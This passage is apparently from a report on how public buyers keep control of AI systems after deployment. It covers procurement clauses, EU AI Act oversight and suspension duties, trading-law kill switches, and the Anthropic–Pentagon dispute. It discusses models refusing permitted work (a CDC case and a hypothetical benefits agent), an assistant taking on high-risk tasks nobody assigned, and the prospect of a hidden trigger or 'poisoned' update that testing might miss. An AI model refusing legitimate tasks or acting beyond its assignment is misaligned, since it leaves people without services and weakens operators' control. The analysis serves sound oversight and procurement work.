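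The company's liability could exceed the value of the contract. Under the False Claims Act, a company that bills the government while knowingly breaking an important contract term may owe triple damages, and its employees can start the lawsuit. Baker Botts, a law firm describing the worst case, argues that every invoice could count as a separate false claim if the developer was not complying. The law firm's notes acknowledge that the Supreme Court sets a demanding test for which breaches count, and a small company that honestly could not know about a developer's breach would have a defence.

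In June, GSA tried to reach the developers through flow-down. It defined four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider) and wrote a companion clause for each. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the requirements would have extended to companies that were not parties to the main contract. But a customer who accepts click-through terms has no power to add any of these clauses. Developers of *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, may also never have heard of the contractor, and PSC (2026) called the duties unworkable for them.

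In the summer comments, Nvidia's Bruce Andrews proposed that obligations "follow the data, not the model’s authorship", and GSA largely accepted this. Under the final text, the contractor passes the terms only to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or running the system. The contractor must use best efforts to check those subcontractors. According to Legal 500, the contractor may rely on their written assurances and existing security certificates. The contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause.

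This is a sensible place to draw the line for data protection, but it leaves a gap in control, because a developer can change or retire a model without handling the government's data. Suppose a cloud company hosts the model on its own servers and the developer never sees a government document. Under the final wording, the flow-down appears not to cover the developer, yet the developer decides when to retire the model and what the next version will be like. The contractor still has to notify the agency, but no written term obliges the developer to notify the contractor.

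Legal 500 advises contractors to update their supplier agreements to get the information the clause requires. A large contractor can do that, but a small one might have to buy the model through a reseller or cloud company that has already accepted government terms. It could also run an open-weight model on its own servers to control the versions itself, although the clause's rules on foreign control would still apply to the model.

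### Would vendors leave?

Vendors' most general objection was that strict terms would leave fewer companies willing to sell to the government. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents government vendors, argued that burdensome requirements would drive firms away and leave agencies less secure. Baker Botts made a similar prediction about AI companies that get only a small part of their revenue from federal sales. If the leading developers left, agencies would have to buy from less capable ones.

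Neither source identifies a vendor that left because of the clause, and companies that would bear the costs have a reason to predict the worst. But even an uncertain threat matters, because an agency that depends on one of three or four leading models loses much of its bargaining power if one developer withdraws.

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and made concessions on most of the disputed points. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency had tried to reduce duplicate duties, clarify definitions and make the clause more workable commercially. But GSA kept the provision that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those that a user accepts by clicking or merely by browsing a website, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, acknowledged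 many improvements but said some parts could still keep technology companies out of the public market.

Precedence protects an official who clicks "I agree" without reading, but it applies only where two terms conflict. The vendor's terms still govern any subject the clause doesn't mention. The March draft, for example, did not directly address when a vendor may suspend service for security reasons, so an agency should read the vendor's suspension terms even though the government's clause ranks above them.

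The March draft also let the parties to an individual order revise the licence, data portability and notice terms by agreement. That list did not include the government's right to suspend or the contractor's duty to provide human oversight. This is a good model for a buyer that has to make concessions, because it keeps a junior official from giving up those controls for a discount.

### What the budget office asks of agencies

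GSA's clause carries out part of OMB's memorandum M-25-22 of April 2025, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. The memorandum is addressed to agencies, so it affects vendors only through the terms agencies put in their contracts.

The policy supports control mainly by protecting agencies against vendor lock-in. Under it, agencies should seek terms on data and model portability, knowledge transfer to agency staff, and clear pricing. An agency that can move to another supplier can credibly threaten to stop using its current one. Legal 500 connects this policy with the final clause's duties to export government data in open or standard formats and to avoid restrictions that materially impair a move to another service.

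Under the memorandum, agencies should also prohibit vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and require notice before a vendor adds new AI features to a product. The notice requirement covers a case that buyers can easily miss, in which an update to ordinary case-management software adds an assistant that summarises files and recommends decisions. Because the agency didn't set out to buy the assistant, it won't have negotiated a way to turn it off. The GSA clause may not apply either if the assistant is incidental to the product.

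### Templates outside the federal government

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI procurement, updated in 2025, are voluntary. They have a version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The high-risk version turns many of the AI Act's duties on providers into contractual promises that the buyer can enforce without waiting for a regulator. One of these promises is to design the system so that people can oversee and interrupt it.

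GSA's final clause gives the buyer a broad right to suspend use but only a qualified promise of the means to do so. The EU's high-risk clauses concentrate on the means, through the system's design and documentation. They are an annex to a main contract, which has to cover matters such as payment and liability. A city that attached them without changing its main contract could still owe full fees after using the system's stop button.

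Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model AI clauses that government buyers can choose from. The clauses distinguish between a seller that uses AI to deliver a service and one that supplies an AI system. The distinction is useful because a buyer needs far more control over a system it will run itself than over a chatbot that a consultant uses to draft a report. In the consultant's case, the buyer mostly needs to know about the use and be able to forbid it.

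The GovAI Coalition, a group of US public agencies that the city of San José started in 2023, offers a template vendor agreement and a fact sheet for vendors to describe their systems. Both are voluntary. For a benefits office without a specialist lawyer, they are probably a more realistic starting point than a federal regulation. A vendor that has already completed the fact sheet for another city also has less reason to object.

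## What must an operator be able to stop by law, whatever the contract says?

Unlike model clauses, which a buyer can leave out of its contract, statutes apply regardless of the contract. The parties also cannot choose their roles under the EU AI Act, which defines the *provider* as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. If the vendor did that, a regulator will treat it as the provider even if the contract assigns that role to the city. The contract may still determine which of them pays for the compliance work.

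*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* describes the opposite mistake of treating a customer's demands as legal duties. A customer may demand audits or notices that the law doesn't require, and a vendor doesn't become subject to the Act by agreeing to them. Contracts should therefore distinguish statutory duties from the customer's own standards. This also helps when the parties renegotiate, because they can trade away only the customer's standards.

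### When the EU duties begin

The Act's main control duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so the city's agent is almost certainly high-risk. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, and *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* still gives that date. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

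| High-risk system | When the duties begin |
|---|---|
| Used for a purpose on the Act's list, such as deciding benefit claims or screening job applicants | December 2, 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | August 2, 2028 |
| On the market before the relevant date and intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| On the market before the relevant date and intended for other users | Only if its design changes significantly |

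The deadline depends on when the vendor first sold that type and model, even if the city bought its copy later. If a vendor sells the first copy of an agent in November 2027 and the city buys the same design in 2029, the city still has until August 2030. Few agents are likely to go that long without a significant change, but a city that buys an agent in late 2026 may have to rely on its contract for a stop control for more than three years.

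### Human oversight

Under the current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a high-risk system must reach its deployer in a form that lets the people overseeing it monitor its operation, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it so that it halts "in a safe state". The Act defines a *deployer* as an organisation that uses a system under its own authority, which here means the city.

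The duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a vendor can argue that its product needs less oversight. The provider may also leave some oversight measures for the deployer to carry out. A vendor might claim that it complies because its manual tells staff how to disconnect the agent from the payment system. The article doesn't specify whether staff must be able to stop payments while the agent goes on reading claims.

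"Safe state" is probably the most useful phrase for a city. An agent that stops while a hundred wrongly approved payments are still queued has arguably not reached a safe state. The city can cite this wording when it asks the vendor to list unfinished actions after every halt.

### The provider's duty to correct or disable

The law sometimes requires the vendor to stop the system. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also inform deployers, but the article sets no notice period. Even if the city has negotiated ninety days' notice of any suspension, the vendor cannot keep a non-compliant system running for that long.

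The words "as appropriate" leave the vendor some choice, which the contract can guide. For example, it could require the vendor to disable only the faulty function, or restore an earlier compliant version, whenever the law allows either.

Article 20 doesn't cover every harmful fault. If city staff load the wrong rent table and the agent underpays a thousand tenants, the system may still comply fully with the Act. The vendor must help investigate once it learns of a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but the article doesn't require it to correct a compliant system, so the city needs a support clause that does.

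### Becoming the provider by accident

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, another organisation can become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Only the rule on names expressly allows a contract to allocate the obligations differently. A city that puts its logo on the agent can therefore agree that the vendor keeps the provider's duties, but it cannot rely on that exception if it substantially modifies the agent.

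A modification is *substantial* if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the *conformity assessment* and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. The conformity assessment is the check before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies this test to a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer adds attendance records and video analysis and starts using the software for promotions, it has probably made a substantial modification. The answer is unclear if the retailer only adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off using settings the vendor provides, or if the vendor replaces the underlying model and accuracy changes significantly. CERRE is a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition,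 but the paper mostly identifies questions for regulators to answer.

The manager in the earlier example, who lowered the agent's fraud threshold from 80 to 60, could face this problem. If the vendor assessed every threshold from 50 to 90, it foresaw the change, but if it assessed only 80, the change might have made the city the provider. CERRE points out that providers decide how broadly to define the assessment, which affects who pays for reassessment later. A vendor can save money with a narrow assessment and leave its customers with the consequences. Before signing, the city should get a list of the changes the assessment covers.

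A city that becomes the provider also takes on the duty to correct or disable the system, and the original provider is no longer responsible for that version. The city could therefore be legally responsible for correcting a model whose weights it has never had access to. It must also have the system assessed again, although it need not repeat tests on parts that the change did not affect.

The original provider must help the new one. Under the amended Article 25, this includes handing over technical documents, disclosing known limitations and ways the system can fail, and giving access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppose the city licenses a general office assistant and benefits officers start using it to rank claims. CERRE considers a similar case, in which personnel staff use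 a general assistant to compare job candidates, and finds it uncertain whether their employer becomes a provider. If the city does become one, the original provider could withhold the documents the city needs if its acceptable use policy contains a sentence ruling out high-risk uses.

This is harder with agents, because an assistant with access to the city's files might start sorting claims even though nobody assigned it that work. CERRE considers the rule poorly suited to such cases because the rule assumes that somebody deliberately chose the high-risk purpose.

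Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model, tools or components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. According to *Digital omnibus on AI the trilogue deal is done* (2026), the new terms on cooperation and written agreements first appeared in the final compromise between the EU institutions, so older guides may not describe them. The EU also made breaches of these duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

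This gives a small integrator more leverage than it had under GSA's flow-down rules, because it can tell the developer that the law requires them to make such an agreement. But the agreement has to cover only what the integrator needs for its own compliance. The city is not a party to it, and Article 25 does not expressly require the developer to keep an old model available.

### The deployer's duty to suspend

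The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires the city to suspend use of a high-risk system if the city has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The city must also inform the vendor and the *market surveillance authority*, the national regulator for such products, without undue delay. A public authority must not use a system that it finds is missing from the EU's register.

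The Act also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under Article 27, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a public body must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment must describe the human oversight and what the body will do if the risks materialise. The city could use the assessment to name the manager who may suspend the agent at night.

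None of this guarantees that the manager can do so. Suppose the agent came onto the market in January 2028, so no grace period applies. At 9 pm on a Friday that March, the manager discovers that it has been counting disability payments as earnings and rejecting disabled tenants' claims. The city must suspend it, but the vendor runs both the agent and the claims website on its own servers. The contract provides no pause function and allows the city to suspend the agent only on thirty days' notice. The helpdesk provided under the contract doesn't open until 9 am on Monday.

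The notice term does not excuse the city, because a private agreement cannot postpone a statutory duty. The manager can cancel the agent's keys to the city's case database and payment system, which prevents wrong payments and keeps new decisions out of the city's records. But claimants keep using the website, and the agent keeps emailing rejections in the city's name. At ten decisions an hour, the agent will make 600 before the helpdesk opens. If 5% of those decisions concern tenants with disability payments, 30 households may receive a wrongful rejection.

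It is doubtful whether the city has suspended use at this point. Article 26 does not define the term, and an agent that is still sending decisions looks very much like one in use. The city could argue that a system its staff cannot interrupt fails Article 14 and that Article 20 therefore obliges the vendor to fix it. The vendor would reply that cancelling the keys is the "similar procedure" that Article 14 allows. A regulator is unlikely to settle this over a weekend. A contract that required the vendor to answer an emergency line 24 hours a day and stop the agent within fifteen minutes would have limited the damage to two or three decisions.

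### US rules

US federal agencies have a comparable duty under OMB memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. An agency must stop using *high-impact* AI that does not meet the memorandum's minimum practices, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a written waiver. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The minimum practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe. Agencies had a year to put them in place.

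If nobody finished the impact assessment, a US agency may have to discontinue even a system that works well, whereas the duty to stop under the EU's Article 26 depends on a suspected danger. Officials can check whether a document exists more easily than whether a fundamental right is at risk. But the American test may miss dangerous systems whose paperwork is complete, although the monitoring requirement should catch some of them.

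Like OMB's procurement memorandum, M-25-21 binds only agencies. If a vendor refuses to let an agency test its system, the agency cannot meet the minimum practices and has to stop using the system, but the vendor has broken no federal rule. The agency therefore needs a contractual right to test. M-25-21 also doesn't apply to cities, and because it is an internal instruction, a later administration can withdraw it.

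The main instrument for weapons is the January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a system's functions. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its operators intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from them before continuing. The directive also incorporates the department's AI principles, one of which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show unintended behaviour.

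These are mostly requirements for the weapon's design, so the department has to check them before it fields the system. But the directive governs the department, and its requirements bind a manufacturer only when officials write them into the specification. It does not settle whether a software vendor may disable a component remotely.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires anyone who deploys AI to control critical infrastructure to have only a reasonable risk management policy, which they may write after the system is running. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. An earlier version of the bill would have required them to be able to disable the AI's control and return it to people. Most of the enacted law limits the state's power to restrict computing. Buyers should read the enacted text, because a Montana water utility that relied on a summary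 of the earlier bill might wrongly assume that its vendor had to supply a shutdown mechanism.

### What trading law settled earlier

Financial regulators regulated fast automated systems well before the current AI laws. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule for brokers that let customers' computers send orders to an exchange. A faulty program could place thousands of bad orders in seconds, so the rule requires the broker to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset limits. The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control".

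A broker may buy the software for these controls from an independent vendor, but it must keep the power to set and change them. The rule lets a broker assign only certain regulatory checks by written contract, and only to a customer that is a registered broker and knows the final customer better. The broker remains responsible for those checks. In 2014, the SEC enforced the control requirement against Wedbush Securities, which admitted wrongdoing and paid $2.44 million after it let customers trade through platforms whose risk settings it did not exclusively control.

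Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which sets EU rules for algorithmic trading, requires a firm to have a *kill functionality* that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client produced each order, so it can stop one source without stopping the rest. Compliance staff must at all times have access to the kill function or be able to contact someone who does. A firm that buys or outsources its trading software remains fully responsible for its duties and must have enough knowledge and documentation to meet them.

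This regulation is much more specific than Article 14 of the AI Act. It defines what the stop must achieve and requires that someone can be found to use it. A benefits office could adapt the regulation's wording almost directly by requiring the power to cancel any or all payments the bank has not yet made.

Even a firm with full control of its software can fail to stop it. On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital began using new code in the system that sent its orders to the market, but a technician had not copied the code to one of the eight servers. Before trading began, an internal program sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but nobody acted on them. New orders on the server without the new code then activated a function that Knight no longer used. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old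 function on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of orders of its own and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight lost more than $460 million. In October 2013, it agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the market access rule. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls immediately before orders left its system, and had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident. No vendor prevented Knight's staff from stopping the system. They had the right to stop it and access to every server, but they did not know what to switch off.

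Trading law transfers only partly to AI agents. Every trading order passes through a known connection to an exchange, and cancelling one has a precise meaning. But an agent may send letters, edit records and call other programs, and each of these actions has to be reversed differently. Regulators also license and inspect brokers, but cities don't need to be licensed to run software.

### What only a contract can settle

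Many systems fall outside these laws. A chatbot that answers questions about parking permits is unlikely to be high-risk in the EU, and a US city buying the same chatbot isn't subject to M-25-21. If the chatbot starts citing fines that don't exist, the city's power to stop it depends on the contract and on what its own staff can disconnect.

Where the laws do apply, they don't determine whether the city must keep paying for an agent that Article 26 obliges it to suspend. They also don't entitle the city to a replacement. A vendor that disables a non-compliant agent has done what Article 20 requires, even if thousands of claims are waiting and the previous version complied.

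The AI Act also covers each system separately. CERRE imagines a hospital in which one vendor's software scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second vendor's software uses the score to decide how closely to monitor them for complications afterwards. The first vendor makes a routine update already provided for in its assessment. Its own system improves for elderly patients, but the second system now receives scores unlike any it was tested on and may miss patients who are getting worse. Possibly neither vendor has made a substantial modification. A buyer that connects systems like this needs each vendor to announce updates in advance and take part in joint tests, because the buyer may be the only party that sees the whole chain.

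Finally, most of these duties are owed to the state. A regulator can fine a vendor, but the fine does not restart a benefits service or compensate the city, and each EU country decides how far its regulators may fine public authorities. Even if the city uses the EU's model clauses, it should add a term for the situation in the March 2028 example. The term would require the vendor to carry out a suspension within minutes whenever the city believes in good faith that the law requires one.

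## What did the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon show about control after deployment?

A benefits office wants to be able to stop an agent, but a military buyer may also fear that somebody else will stop a system it needs. The US Defense Department gave that fear as one of its reasons for excluding Anthropic from its supply chain in March 2026. Two courts reviewed the exclusion and reached opposite results, and the litigation produced sworn evidence about what a developer can do to a model once the customer has it.

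### How a usage policy led to an exclusion

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute arose, and most of its facts are undisputed. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Those companies agreed to a usage policy looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat the bans as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

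That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on another department platform, GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services.

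Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each of the two bans. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 pm on February 27 to accept the clause. If he refused, the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The court later said that these threats contradict each other, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger and the second treats it as indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

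On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed formal determinations under two statutes on March 3. The next day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

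How quickly a buyer can stop using a model depends on how it uses the model. The agencies all had the same right to stop using Claude, but they complied at different speeds. The government's personnel office blocked it the same day, and the Treasury had removed it within a week, while the Pentagon gave its own units 180 days. An office whose staff use a chatbot can withdraw it in an afternoon, but a military that has built a model into other systems has to replace it first.

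Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for the company on most of its claims. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one in case No. 26-1049. The parties had argued over four ways a developer might control a deployed model, and the evidence for each was quite different.

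### A ban on certain uses

Michael argued in the four-page memo justifying the designation that Anthropic's restrictions went beyond the law and gave the company an "operational veto". The clause the department wanted would have let it use Claude for anything lawful, and its own lawyers would have decided what was lawful, at least until a court became involved. Under Anthropic's policy, those lawyers could not decide which uses to allow on two subjects.

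But Anthropic gave evidence that it could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the policy. If an officer had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, the company might never have found out.

The memo also claimed that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later explained that he was referring to a meeting in December 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders had said that the department could seek an exception to one of the bans but would have to call the company for permission in real time. Such an exception gives the buyer more freedom than an absolute ban, but it is easier to portray as a veto because the buyer must call the vendor during an operation. Parties that want exceptions would do better to agree on the criteria beforehand, let the buyer apply them, and have the buyer report to the vendor afterwards.

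The government had one example of the bans interfering with a real operation. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive talking to another software company had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The California court found that the record did not show whether the executive was worried about ethics, law or Claude's competence. Anthropic took no action, and before the exclusion Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

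The D.C. Circuit took this episode more seriously. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority accepted evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. Lin treated the bans as an open disagreement about a contract, and the statute before her was aimed at covert acts. The appeals court found it sufficient that the disagreement left the department reasonably unsure what Claude would do.

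### A remote switch

Michael claimed in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In a sworn declaration on March 17, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would do so.

Anthropic answered with a sworn declaration from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. He stated that the company only provides the model to the department or its main contractor. Once they deploy it, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and cannot read the department's prompts. Claude Gov contains a monitoring tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything. The commercial version has safeguards that can intervene in real time.

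The government never rebutted this. Michael's next declaration, a week after his first, no longer mentioned a remote shutdown, and the department later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". Lin concluded that the risk was "entirely unfounded". She also saw the mistake as a reason to hear from a company before excluding it, since Anthropic could easily have corrected the error if anyone had asked.

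Ramasamy works for Anthropic, so his word alone would not settle the matter. His evidence is still fairly strong, because the government had months to contradict him and had been auditing its Anthropic software for malicious intrusions, yet reported no intrusions. His evidence does not cover the cloud companies that host Claude Gov or the contractors that built it into military systems, and whoever runs the servers can presumably turn them off.

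This case differed from the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of how the models were deployed. Anthropic controlled its customers' access to Fable 5.

### Training and new versions

A developer that cannot access a deployed model still decides what the next version will be like. As its remote-switch argument failed, the government relied more on the argument that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version to reflect the company's own moral and policy views. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

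Michael's memo had also warned of "drift", in which a model gets worse as its developer introduces new data. Anthropic replied that a deployed Claude model is static. The company cannot patch it like ordinary software and must train a complete replacement. The department and outside cloud companies then test the replacement on prompts that resemble real tasks, without Anthropic's supervision, and the department decides whether to deploy it. The department can therefore test and refuse an update, rights that many civilian buyers lack.

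Lin found no evidence that these tests were inadequate, and she noted that many defence software vendors could hide something in an update. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its distrust of Anthropic as grounds for concern. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers said the designation she was reviewing would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system. That omission would be strange if the department really feared sabotage.

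The general worry about opacity is better founded than the accusation against Anthropic. If a fault appears in one out of every 10,000 relevant prompts, a test of 1,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. A deliberate fault triggered only by a particular phrase would be even harder to find. No amount of testing can give a buyer complete confidence in a developer. This is a reason to test every developer's models and keep the previous version available, but it is not evidence that a particular developer is a saboteur.

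### The model's refusals

A model can also decline a task because of how its developer trained it. Nobody has to intervene for this to happen, and cutting off the developer's access to the system doesn't prevent it. The government based its best argument on a refusal of this kind.

In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov. The California court found that Anthropic worked promptly with the CDC to fix the problem, and that there was no sign of malice or an unhappy customer.

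The D.C. Circuit inferred from the refusals that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", as Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The court found that the department could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

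This can be reconciled with the finding in California that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy. Anthropic could not impose the policy on a model that the department was already running, but it could train a later model to decline certain requests. That limit would apply if the department deployed the later model.

There was still little evidence of such a failure in a military system. A commercial model's caution about questions on disease is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would handle a missile defence task. Refusals are easier to detect than sabotage, because a tester can give the model the task and see whether it complies. But tests could miss rare refusals in unfamiliar situations, and an operator may have no way to override one when it happens.

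Acceptance tests and a fallback process would deal with much of this if the contract lists the tasks the model must perform. A city could write such a list for an agent that might refuse to read a claimant's account of domestic violence.

### Why the courts disagreed

The department had issued designations under two statutes, which Congress wrote at different times and in different words. Anthropic had to challenge each designation separately. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares the statutes' definitions.

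| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
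| Result | The court set the designation aside | The court upheld the designation |

Lin found no basis under section 3252 for believing that Anthropic was an adversary that might secretly subvert a system, because asking questions or insisting on contract terms does not make a vendor an adversary. The department also skipped required steps. It never explained why less drastic measures would not work, and the risk assessment came from Michael, the negotiator, instead of the intelligence official specified in the department's rules.

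The D.C. Circuit held that FASCSA does not require a bad motive, though according to Steptoe it did not dispute that section 3252 does. In the majority's view, a developer that trains a model to decline certain tasks "manipulates" the product, even if it does so openly and for good reasons. The majority also resolved doubts about FASCSA in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

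Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed FASCSA to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and had not meant it for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

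Her objection is strong. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic quotes the majority in its rehearing petition as defining "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Every developer does that to its model. An integrator that programs an agent to stop when its error rate rises is also controlling how the product works. The statute also requires the secretary to find a significant risk and conclude that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. But if courts defer heavily on those findings too, these requirements may not restrain a determined official very much.

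The wording of the statutes explains only part of the disagreement, because the courts also split on the Constitution. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She relied on statements by Hegseth and Trump, and on a memo in which Michael complained about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential. Lin was reviewing much broader measures, including the ban on any business between Anthropic and military contractors, which the government's lawyers did not try to defend, but the two courts also interpreted the same events differently.

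The judges also differed over whether Anthropic should have had a hearing before the decision. Lin held that it should have. The D.C. Circuit was satisfied that the department had notified the company promptly and let it contest the decision afterwards.

The FASCSA exclusion therefore remains in force, although the California ruling blocks the other measures. The National Law Review advises defence contractors to treat the exclusion as an active requirement. But Steptoe notes that by mid-October the department had not posted the formal order needed to apply it broadly. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to reconsider, with all its judges if necessary. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18.

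### What OpenAI agreed to

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. It published a description of the contract and some extracts, but not the full text. The published terms let the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. But OpenAI said that it shared Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and to AI that directs autonomous weapons, and that it would enforce those limits largely by technical means.

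| | Anthropic's arrangement before the dispute | OpenAI's agreement, as OpenAI describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On systems that Anthropic cannot reach | Only in the cloud, not on devices in the field |
| The developer's staff | Respond to feedback and cannot see prompts | Security-cleared employees stay involved |
| Safeguards outside the model | A monitor that Anthropic cannot read and that cannot block anything | Filters that OpenAI runs and can update |
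| Limits on use | A flat ban on two uses | Any lawful use, with limits that refer to existing law and policy |

If this description is accurate, the department excluded a developer that had no technical means of interfering with its deployed models and signed with OpenAI, which operates safeguards around its own. OpenAI gave up part of its legal right to restrict uses but kept more technical means of restricting them than Anthropic had. A buyer worried mainly about interruption would normally prefer the department's arrangement with Anthropic.

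In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about them. He runs OpenAI's main rival and had just lost the department as a customer, so his judgement needs support from the contract terms.

The limit on autonomous weapons in the published terms of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon applies where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department's directive on such weapons requires only "appropriate" human judgment, and the department can rewrite the directive. OpenAI maintained that the contract holds the department to the rules in force when they signed, but outsiders cannot check that against the full text.

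After criticism of the surveillance terms, OpenAI and the department added language in early March against intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The word "intentionally" still leaves room for an operation aimed at foreigners that incidentally collects a great deal about Americans. Anthropic had been concerned partly about that kind of case, in which an AI system gathers more about Americans than its user intended.

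OpenAI's filters could matter more than the contract's wording. If OpenAI can detect and block a forbidden use, it has a protection that Anthropic never had. But cloud access only helps if the filters can identify the use, and a request to summarise a thousand location records looks much the same whether they track foreign soldiers or American protesters.

### Should a buyer accept a vendor's limits?

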